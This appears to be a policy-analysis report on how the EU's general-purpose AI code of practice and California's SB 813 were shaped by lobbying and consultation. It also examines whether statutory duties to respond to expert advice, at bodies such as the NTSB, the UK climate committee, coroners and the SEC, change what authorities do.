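In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord finds that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress, who side disproportionately with private interests. He adds that groups may decide whether to run a public campaign based on how likely they are to win. If so, a raw success rate partly measures how well groups predict outcomes.

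### How the EU consulted on its code of practice

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and split the work between four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most advanced models. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests at stake, unlike the company employees on JTC 21.

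The chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI worked quickly, taking comments on the first draft until 28 November 2024, on the second until 15 January 2025 and on the third until 30 March. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

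Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and campaigners objected to this more than to anything else about the procedure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reported that about 350 of the nearly 400 organisations that took part in the drafting had no access to these workshops. Fifteen of the invited providers, nearly half, were American companies.

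Everyone else attended plenaries and working group meetings online. They submitted questions in advance through a polling platform, where others could vote for the questions they liked, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. To speak, they had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, and one participant said that officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

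In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but that matters less when a company can question the chairs directly.

### What changed from draft to draft

The second draft is the most useful for tracing influence, because the chairs added boxes explaining their changes and often said what respondents had wanted. The table tracks three features of the code.

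| Feature | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" testing, with no listed exemptions | Only for risks that meet set conditions | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed as a systemic risk | Listed | Optional | Not listed |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Included as examples | Dropped | None |

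The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) expected developers to ensure enough independent expert testing before releasing a model with systemic risk. Some respondents wanted a stricter rule, and others wanted testing to be voluntary. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that providers had argued that the field of outside assessors was still immature and that the measure could become a requirement for prior approval.

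That draft limited the duty to two situations. A developer needed outside assessors if it could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could do the work internally and give its reasons. A developer could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

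The third draft stated the duty to use outside evaluators more firmly, and the final code kept it. Under the final code, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The companies that wanted testing to be voluntary did not get their way, but the shortage of assessors they had complained about became a ground for exemption. How often developers must use outside evaluators will depend heavily on how many qualified evaluators there are.

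Providers had a clearer success with the deadline for risk reports. The first draft would have required them to send the AI Office their safety report on a model before putting the model on the market, and they worried that this implied a need for approval. In response, the chairs made the report due at release in the second draft, and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The request, the reason and the change all appear in one published document, which is rare. Under the change, the office may not receive a report until release day, which is too late to raise a concern before the public starts using the model.

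Developers must assess every risk on the list of systemic risks. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft folded automated research into loss of human oversight and added a second category of risks that developers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" into the second category, using identical wording in confidential papers for EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers. The third draft moved discrimination into that category.

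ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in March 2025 that the drafts of the code weakened the Act. Discrimination did not return to the list of specified risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues confirm that the final code does not include equity concerns among them.

It is not always known who asked for a change. The second draft suggested indicators that outsiders could have checked, such as giving assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The third draft dropped them all. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, but their opening statement did not link the decision to anyone's comments.

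Some requests for stronger wording also succeeded temporarily. Various respondents asked the chairs to spell out the main duties in the EU's whistleblower law, and the second draft did so. The third draft replaced most of that text with a promise not to retaliate and a yearly reminder of any AI Office mailbox for complaints. The law bound companies either way, so neither change affected their legal duties much. A simple count of changes would still give this episode the same weight as the removal of discrimination.

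### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded at the end of April 2025 that technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the code. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

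The second half of his reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own documents, since the second and third drafts list provider workshops among the main features of the process. A better defence would have been Article 56, which gives providers the leading role. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. There is also a practical case for separate workshops, as only providers could explain how a measure would fit into their testing. But that does not explain why the other participants never received the minutes they had been expecting.

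The campaigners also questioned the consortium of consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said that the consortium reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One member, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, counted Google and Meta among its corporate members. An academic expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict but could be a problem. Nobody has shown that a summary was slanted, but when hundreds of submissions arrive within weeks, whoever summarises them has some control over what the chairs notice. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups took their concerns to the European Ombudsman in June.

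In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for that part of the code called it the best framework of its kind in the world. They said it reflected feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They also said it had required difficult trade-offs under "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which side had lost in each one.

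Some of the strongest pressure came from outside the consultation. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. Because companies may decline to sign the code, they have bargaining power that no charity has, however good its comments. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". After the concessions, Google signed but Meta refused.

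The end of the process is the hardest part to follow. After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version in private for more than three months. According to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), leading American developers had privileged access during this period. Because there was no fourth public draft, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the March comments from that of anything companies or governments said later.

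### How much a matching change proves

The drafts can show that a text changed, in which direction and roughly when. They also show that the companies did not get everything they wanted, because the duty to use outside evaluators survived. Consultation did have some effect on the text, because the chairs moved the reporting deadline in direct response to providers.

Showing that a request caused a change is harder. The chairs removed discrimination from the list of systemic risks exactly as Google and Microsoft had requested, but they may have had a legal reason to do so. The AI Act defines systemic risks as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also discriminate, so discrimination may not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite systems for screening job applications that disadvantage candidates by gender and race. But the chairs had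 listed discrimination in two drafts under the same definition, so they had not thought the Act ruled it out. The two companies had also sent their papers to national governments, and it is not known whether the chairs read them.

The published drafts alone cannot show how much lobbying mattered, because that depends on what the chairs would have done without it. Suppose the chairs had a 60% chance of removing discrimination from a draft without lobbying and an 80% chance with it. In a hundred cases with lobbying, they would remove discrimination from eighty drafts, but they would have removed it from sixty of those anyway. Lobbying would explain twenty of the eighty removals, or a quarter. If the chance without lobbying were 10%, lobbying would explain seventy of the eighty.

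Minutes of the provider workshops, the individual submissions and the chairs' reasons for each major change would narrow the range of possible explanations. The boxes in the second draft came close to providing such reasons, and disclosed more than the public usually learns about how a standard's text was decided. They described the views of "providers" and "other stakeholders" without naming anyone, so readers could see which group had prevailed but not whether one company's objection had outweighed fifty others.

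### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that signed the code have continued to discuss it with the AI Office. On 2 February 2026, the office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office chairs the taskforce, whose members are signatories. Only model providers can sign the code, so campaigners and academics cannot qualify that way. The rules of procedure and member list are public, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

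The Commission also publishes short news items about the meetings. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' use and behaviour in practice could add to the tests that developers run before release. The meeting also covered web crawling and copyright, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

These meetings could change what the code requires in practice without changing its text. For example, the exemption from outside evaluation depends on what makes one model "similarly safe" to another. If the AI Office and the signatories agreed on a generous reading, fewer models would go to outside evaluators, and others would have no new draft to compare or comment on. The Advisory Forum could give its own view of that reading only if asked.

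## How California's proposed standards commission became a set of working groups

For ten weeks in the summer of 2026, California's Senate Bill 813 included a state commission that would have written AI safety standards, with seats for consumer and worker representatives. The proposal went further than anything in the EU, where the Advisory Forum only advises and the grant-funded groups on JTC 21 cannot vote on finished drafts. But the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September did not create the commission. Some press reports said that it did, which was an easy mistake to make because even the Senate's final analysis of the bill reprinted cost estimates for the commission.

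The versions of the bill differ most in who decides what counts as safe, though the last version is close to the first on that point.

### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" (MROs), private bodies that would certify AI developers. A body applying to become an MRO would send the state's Attorney General a plan for auditing developers and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks. The Attorney General could approve or reject the plan but not change it, and approval would last three years.

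If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence in court unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally. In April 2025 the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. They warned that if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The staff also feared that MROs, competing for developers' business, might lower their standards to win it.

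The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an MRO and so set standards under the scheme it was promoting. It told the committee's staff that probably only a handful of bodies had the necessary expertise, and it counted itself among them.

McNerney agreed to weaken the defence. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could rebut this with evidence. He also agreed that the Attorney General would make rules on MROs' conflicts of interest, with input from stakeholders. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May.

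### A commission closed to industry employees

In January 2026 McNerney dropped the liability benefit and renamed the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). A new state commission, rather than the Attorney General, would approve them. The Governor would choose six of its eight members. Members could not work for an AI developer or a company that deployed AI, or own shares in AI companies except through a fund. They would also have to wait a year after leaving the commission before taking a job with an IVO.

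This commission would have compared the IVOs' standards and sent written advice to the Governor, the Legislature and state agencies, none of which would have had to reply. Each IVO would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk. The commission would not have written standards itself, and it could have rejected an applicant but not rewritten its plan.

The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. The Senate's January analysis lists an unusual mix of opponents, including the technology trade association TechNet, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the state's consumer lawyers.

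### Seven reserved seats

McNerney rewrote the bill again in June, this time with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules on their ethics and financial independence. Neither bill would take effect without the other, according to McNerney's office in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

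The new commission would write voluntary standards itself, at two levels. A minimum standard would set out what a system needed to comply with state law, and an advanced standard would describe systems that went well beyond that. IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. Independent experts could also submit their own advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

The bill reserved each of the seven seats for a particular interest or office. Amendments in July changed who would fill some of them.

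| Seat | Who would fill it, June | Who would fill it, July |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor's appointee | Governor's appointee |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor's appointee | Governor's appointee |
| Academic expert on AI safety | Governor's appointee | Governor's appointee |
| Civil society | Governor's appointee | Assembly Speaker's appointee |
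| Workers | Governor's appointee | Senate Rules Committee's appointee |
| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board | An accountant appointed by the Governor |
| Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In January McNerney wanted to keep AI companies' employees off the commission. By June he was reserving two of its seven seats for them, and the ban on owning AI shares was gone. Within six months California had thus moved from an approach like the EU Scientific Panel's to one like the Advisory Forum's, just as the commission gained the power to write standards.

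The bill set no voting rule. Under a simple majority, if the two business members had opposed a standard that the civil society and worker members supported, the academic, the accountant and the Attorney General would have decided the outcome, and the Governor would have appointed two of those three.

### The arguments in July

The July amendments partly met Encode's request for appointments by the Legislature. The Governor's appointees fell from five to four, which was still a majority. The Governor would have had only three if the accountancy board's president had kept the accountancy seat. The record attributes the change to that seat to unspecified "stakeholder feedback".

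The California Chamber of Commerce wanted larger changes. It doubted that any seven people could judge technical standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This objection is fair against a commission that works alone, but weaker against one that can call on outside experts, as the bill required.

The Chamber also pointed out that the bill did not specify how the commission would adopt a standard. Ordinary state regulations must go through public notice and comment, and courts can review them. If companies felt obliged to follow the commission's standards, the state would in practice be regulating them without those safeguards. A campaign group could have made the same complaint, since the safeguards protect anyone who wants to object.

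Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took both points seriously. They suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the full commission. They also suggested that the commission adopt standards through the state's rulemaking procedure. The agreed amendments included none of these suggestions. They provided that the commission "shall" rather than "may" consult outsiders, though only "as appropriate", and directed it to follow existing frameworks where practicable. They also made an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The committee approved the bill 11 to 2.

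### How the commission disappeared

On 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee considered the cost. Its staff expected the commission to need continuing funding, probably totalling tens of millions of dollars, partly to hire AI experts who would turn the working groups' comments into standards. They also noted that the agency due to house the commission had opened only on 1 July.

The state's Department of Technology objected too, although the bill gave it no duties. The department already makes recommendations on frontier AI under SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. It argued that two bodies working on similar issues could produce competing standards and would tire stakeholders by consulting them twice.

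The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 13 August with the commission still in it. On 24 August McNerney amended the bill to remove the commission and give its remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology. Neither the bill's history nor the published analyses gives a reason. The release from McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, does not mention the commission. Objections about cost, overlap and expertise were on record by then, but no document connects any of them to the decision. Legislators, unlike agencies under a comply-or-explain duty, do not have to explain their amendments.

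A smaller change followed two days later. The text of 24 August barred IVOs from any financial dependence on the companies they assessed. The final text lets IVOs accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates", provided the payment does not depend on the result. But a company can hire a different assessor next time, so the Judiciary Committee staff's worry about a race to the bottom still applies.

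The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed the same day by 37 to 0.

### What the signed law requires

By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for becoming an IVO, the criteria for choosing among applicants, and the procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent enough to use them. The agency does not have to write a safety standard, so private assessors would decide much of what counts as safe, as in 2025. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the law no longer depends on AB 1405.

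| Version | Who would set the safety standard | What the state would have to do about outside advice | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private MROs | Nothing | Defence against most injury claims |
| May 2025 | Private MROs | Seek input on the rules for MROs | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private IVOs | Invite comments on the commission's findings | None specified |
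| July 2026 | Seven-member commission | Convene working groups | Audit is relevant evidence |
| Signed law | Private IVOs, using their own metrics | Convene working groups and report their findings | Audit is relevant evidence |

No version required anyone to answer the advice.

### What the agency owes its working groups

The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but nobody else is guaranteed a place. A group of six engineers and two safety researchers would satisfy the law. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". Workers and civil society therefore lost their reserved seats, while AI companies kept a right to take part. Requiring engineers from competing companies makes it harder for one company to insert advice that suits only itself, but all developers have an interest in cheap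 and lenient assessments.

The agency must convene these groups and report their findings to the Legislature. It does not have to follow their advice, reply to it or give reasons for rejecting it. The law also does not expressly require the agency to consider the findings, though the agency must consider existing standards and best practices. The signed law therefore rates "none" on the five-step scale of duties to act on advice, although it separately imposes a duty to consult.

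The July commission would have had no greater duty than that to its own working groups. But its seven members would have made the decision themselves, so they would have needed no reply. For the interests with a seat, the design was closest to a duty to follow, at the opposite end of the scale. Losing the commission therefore hurt civil society and workers more than a change of adviser would have.

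The report to the Legislature could partly substitute for a reply. Suppose a working group finds that assessors are lenient with companies that pay them, and recommends paying assessors from a common fund instead. If the report includes this finding and the agency ignores it in its criteria, a legislator can ask why. However, the agency writes the report, and because the law sets no deadline for it, the report could arrive after the criteria are final.

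State rulemaking law might fill the gap. California's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency that adopts a regulation to summarise each objection or recommendation it receives and either change the text or explain why it did not. SB 813 does not settle whether the IVO criteria count as regulations, and the Chamber raised much the same uncertainty in July. If the criteria are regulations, a member of a working group could submit the group's findings as a public comment, and the agency would have to respond, which SB 813 itself does not require.

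The law imposes one small duty to explain, which falls on the assessors. An IVO that redacts part of its annual report must describe what it removed and justify the removal, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Who supported the final law

Fathom supported the idea throughout. In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, it argued that IVOs could update their methods as fast as the technology changed. It also expected developers to compete for verification and thought California's scheme could become a de facto national standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in August. Encode also supported the final bill, although it no longer included the commission whose appointments Encode had wanted to share.

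Anthropic backed the law as a "simple but important step" towards a supply of evaluators who can "check the homework" of developers. It said more work was needed to make developers adopt safeguards that outside experts evaluate, in line with Dario Amodei's call for mandatory testing. OpenAI is not among the bill's recorded supporters or opponents. The July committee analysis mentions OpenAI only as a supporter of an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires audits.

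The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill after the commission was removed. It called a state scheme for IVOs premature and doubted that the law would ensure their competence. It also objected that the law gives "identified standards" weight in lawsuits without defining them. The text supports this complaint. An audit is relevant evidence if it follows a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law does not define when a standard has been identified. Because the working groups exist partly to help identify standards, a court may have to decide whether a benchmark recommended by one of them counts. If the benchmark counts, the engineers and safety experts in that group could influence lawsuits even if the agency never responds to them.

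## Whether a duty to respond changes what public bodies do

California's Government Operations Agency does not have to answer its working groups' advice. Several older laws do require a reply to advice in transport safety, climate policy, finance and the investigation of deaths, and one has already applied to advice about AI. None sets a penalty for a missing or weak reply, so they work mainly through publicity.

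### What the laws require

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to respond formally in writing to each recommendation. The response must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. It must include a timetable for anything the Secretary accepts and detailed reasons for anything the Secretary refuses. The NTSB must publish each recommendation and its response in a free public database. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) repeats the 90-day limit and shortens it to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

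Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, the Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends five-year limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets. If the government sets a budget at a different level, it must publish its reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must respond to the points it raises.

In England and Wales, a coroner whose investigation reveals a risk of further deaths must write to whoever could reduce it, such as a hospital, a company or a minister. The recipient must reply within 56 days, explaining what it has done or plans to do, or why it plans no action.

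The EU's three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, write guidelines for national regulators. Each regulator has two months to confirm that it complies or intends to comply, or to explain why not. If a regulator does not comply, the European authority must publish that fact, but it decides case by case whether to publish the regulator's reasons.

| Source of the advice | Who must reply | Deadline | What the reply must contain |
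|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | US Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | A decision, with a timetable or reasons |
| Climate Change Committee's yearly report | UK government | 15 October | A response to the points raised |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Whoever receives the report | 56 days | Action, or reasons for taking none |
| European financial authorities | National regulators | Two months | Compliance, or reasons for refusing |
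| Investor Advisory Committee | US Securities and Exchange Commission | "Promptly" | An assessment and any planned action |

Only the last of these advisers is a committee of people chosen to represent outside interests. The others are investigators, experts or public authorities, so their record is evidence about the duty to reply but provides little evidence about balanced membership.

### Whether the replies arrive

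Coroners have the most trouble getting answers. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France et al., 2023) examined coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022 and found that about half of the expected replies were missing from the judiciary's website. Some of those replies may have been sent but not published, though outsiders can't see them in either case. The Chief Coroner, who oversees the system, has since begun to publish the names of those who have not replied.

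A hospital trust or a small company may receive one such report in several years, and few people will notice if it ignores the deadline. The British government must send Parliament a reply to the climate committee every year by a date fixed by law, so a missed reply would be easy to spot.

The NTSB falls somewhere in between, and Congress has kept returning to the subject. In 2002 it ordered transport and pipeline officials to "fully comply" with section 1135 so that recommendations on pipeline safety got timely responses, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Section 1135 already bound these officials, so their replies had presumably been slow. A year later Congress required regular reports on unfinished recommendations about passenger vans, railway crossings and drivers' medical certificates. If a report was more than 30 days late, the NTSB had to tell Congress.

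In 2010 Congress began requiring the Secretary to report to it each year on recommendations about airlines. The report must cover recommendations that the Secretary has accepted but not completed, explain each missed deadline, and repeat the reasons for recent refusals. The department therefore has to explain itself to a body with power over its budget, which is a power coroners lack.

Many of the NTSB's recommendations go to states, companies and associations that section 1135 does not bind. The Board can only ask these recipients to answer within 90 days, and the first tip in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* is "Please respond." The Board lists a recommendation as awaiting a response until it receives a useful one.

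No statute obliges the British government to answer the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office. The committee published recommendations on the use of AI in public services in 2020 and later had to ask what had become of them. A single reply would not have solved this problem, since a minister can accept a recommendation one year and do nothing the next. The committee needed something like the timetable and yearly report that the US Secretary of Transportation must produce on airline safety.

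### What authorities do when they refuse

The NTSB's longest argument with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is about the rule that lets infants fly on an adult's lap. After a crash at Sioux City in 1989, the Board recommended that the FAA require child seats for infants. The FAA eventually declined. It reasoned that parents who had to buy an extra ticket would sometimes drive instead, and that more people would die because driving is much more dangerous than flying.

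Outsiders could check this reason because it depended on the share of families that would switch to driving, which researchers could try to measure. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States. If more than roughly 5% to 10% of the families switched, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. When an authority has a good case for refusing, supporters of the duty want it to give a reason like this, so a scorecard that counted the refusal as a failure would be misleading.

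The European duty produced a similarly clear refusal in 2016. The European Banking Authority had said that the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses applied to banks of every size. Britain's two financial regulators announced that they would follow all of its guidelines on pay except that one, because they read the law as allowing lighter rules for smaller firms. Banks and investors knew exactly where the regulators stood, but having to explain themselves in public did not change the regulators' decision.

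In climate policy, the duty to give reasons covers only the size of the carbon budget. In 2021 the government adopted the committee's figure for the sixth budget, a cut of 78% from 1990 levels by 2035. The committee had based this figure partly on people eating less meat and dairy, but the government's announcement said it was not following each of the committee's policy recommendations and mentioned people's freedom to choose their diet. By accepting the figure, the government avoided the statutory duty to explain a departure, although it had rejected part of the plan for meeting the budget.

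The same thing could easily happen with an AI standard. An agency might accept its advisers' recommendation that developers keep the risk of loss of control "low" but reject every test the advisers proposed for measuring that risk. A duty to explain departures from advice would need to cover the tests as well.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined how members of the UK Parliament referred to the committee. Members treated it as a trusted source of information and used its analysis to press for more ambitious policy. This supports one step in the theory, that somebody has to use the advice against the government. It is weaker evidence that the committee influenced government decisions, because members who already wanted stricter policy had good reason to quote a committee that agreed with them.

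Some replies are hard to classify. Air pollution contributed to the asthma attack that killed Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner, in 2013. In 2021 the coroner called for legally binding limits on particulate pollution based on the World Health Organization's guidelines. The government replied that it would consult on new targets, but it did not commit to those guidelines. In 2023 it set a limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, to be met by 2040. That had been the WHO's figure when the coroner wrote, but the WHO had since halved it. One researcher might record the recommendation as accepted, another as partly accepted, and a third as refused.

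### The SEC's advisers on AI

In December 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, recommended guidance on what companies should tell investors about AI. The advice was about disclosure, so it would not have created a safety standard. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether a duty to respond changes what public bodies do, because a standing committee gave advice on AI and the law required the SEC to respond.

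Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the committee's members represent individual and institutional investors, older people and state regulators. The SEC appoints most of them. Congress exempted the committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the Act's requirement that membership be "fairly balanced" does not apply. No one employed by a company that issues securities may chair the committee.

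Each time the committee submits a recommendation, the SEC must "promptly" issue a public statement that assesses it and discloses what action, if any, the SEC intends to take. The SEC does not have to agree or act. This duty is stricter than a bare duty to respond, because a reply that merely noted the recommendation would not assess it. But "promptly" sets no deadline after which the SEC would be in breach.

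The committee wanted three things, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025):

- Companies should adopt a definition of "artificial intelligence".
- They should disclose how their boards oversee its use, if they do.
- They should report separately on how they use AI and, where material, on its effects on their internal operations and on consumers.

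The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's main complaint was a "lack of consistency" that made companies hard to compare, as Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The committee's request was fairly modest. Its draft would have fitted the AI guidance into existing disclosure rules, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

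Fourteen members voted for the recommendation on 4 December, two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). One member, John Gulliver, published a dissent.

By then the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already turned the idea down. The minutes show that he spoke before lunch and that the vote came near the end of the afternoon. He said existing rules already required companies to report on AI if the information was material, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as saying investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules".

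This is a respectable reason, but it doesn't address the committee's complaint. Two companies can each report everything material about AI and still mean different things by the term, so an investor can't compare them. In a written assessment, the SEC would have had to say whether it thought the inconsistency was exaggerated, harmless or too expensive to fix.

Atkins's remarks are also a poor match for the response the statute requires. The Commission, of which he is one member, must respond once the committee submits a recommendation, and the committee had not yet done so. A later speech would satisfy the duty only if it gave the Commission's assessment of the recommendation. Atkins spoke about AI again in March 2026 at a government round table on strategy and governance, described in Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

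The SEC's *Investor Advisory Committee* page, last updated on 11 August 2026, lists the recommendation with no reply from the Commission. It shows no replies to the committee's other recommendations either, so the SEC may have answered without the page recording it. But eight months after the vote, a reader who checked this page, the obvious place to look, could not tell whether the SEC had answered. The clearest public answer was still the one Atkins gave before the committee voted.

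### How the SEC answered earlier advice

The SEC's older record is easier to follow because the Office of the Investor Advocate, which represents investors within the SEC, used to compile it. The office's 2017 report to Congress, *Report on Objectives*, includes a table of all the committee's recommendations and the SEC's responses. The table lists fourteen recommendations, made between October 2012 and June 2016.

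For three of the recommendations, the entry under "SEC Response" is only "Pending". The oldest, on impartiality in releasing early results of shareholder votes, dated from October 2014 and had been pending for more than two and a half years. The office warned that the SEC might have been working on some subjects in private, but private work does not meet the statute's requirement for a public statement.

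Most of the other entries describe later SEC actions, such as proposing a rule or asking for comments, and seldom show whether the SEC assessed the advice.

| What the committee recommended | What the SEC had done by mid-2017 |
|---|---|
| Settle share trades in one day instead of three (2015) | Adopted two days, and discussed the advice when it did so |
| Run no trial of larger minimum price steps for shares (2014) | Approved a two-year trial |
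| Require brokers to put retail clients' interests first when advising them (2013) | Asked for public comments |
| Ask Congress for fees to fund inspections of advisers (2013) | Never asked for the fees, but gave inspections priority |

The first of these comes closest to what the law seems to intend. The SEC adopted part of the advice, addressed it by name and said it might go further. American markets moved to one-day settlement in May 2024, nine years after the recommendation. A researcher counting acceptances would have recorded a compromise in 2017 and a success in 2024, although by then many other people had asked for the same thing.

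The table has since disappeared. In 2017 the SEC's Office of the Investor Advocate wrote that each of its reports to Congress summarised the SEC's responses, but the contents page of its *Report on Activities* for the 2025 fiscal year lists no such section. The Investor Advocate, Cristina Martin Firvida, announced in that report that she would leave in January 2026, and the committee's page showed her seat as vacant in August. Only nine of the nineteen members from December were still on the committee.

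A duty that relies on publicity needs somebody to keep a list of unanswered advice. Under the theory, the advisers would do this because they remember what they asked for. The example of the SEC's committee suggests that advisers can soon forget, and that the law should require the authority or an outside body to publish the list.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That figure includes recipients who have no legal duty to reply, so it does not prove that a duty to respond works.

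The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees with its advisory committees at a similar rate, though its duty to respond is much weaker. The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, but it does not have to publish a reply, as the Secretary of Transportation must do for the NTSB. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the committees' advice from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's actions and found that they agreed 78% of the time.

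When the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations, it was stricter than they were about three-quarters of the time, for example by refusing a drug they favoured. This suggests that it did not usually overrule them to please drug companies. In the best-known case, however, the FDA was more lenient. In November 2020, no adviser supported treating the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as sufficient evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three of the advisers resigned.

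An acceptance rate depends on the kind of advice as well as on the authority's willingness to listen, so the similar rates do not show that a duty to respond is useless. The FDA chooses the questions, and its advisers vote on a particular product with the evidence in front of them, whereas the NTSB picks its own subjects and may ask for a rule that takes ten years to write.

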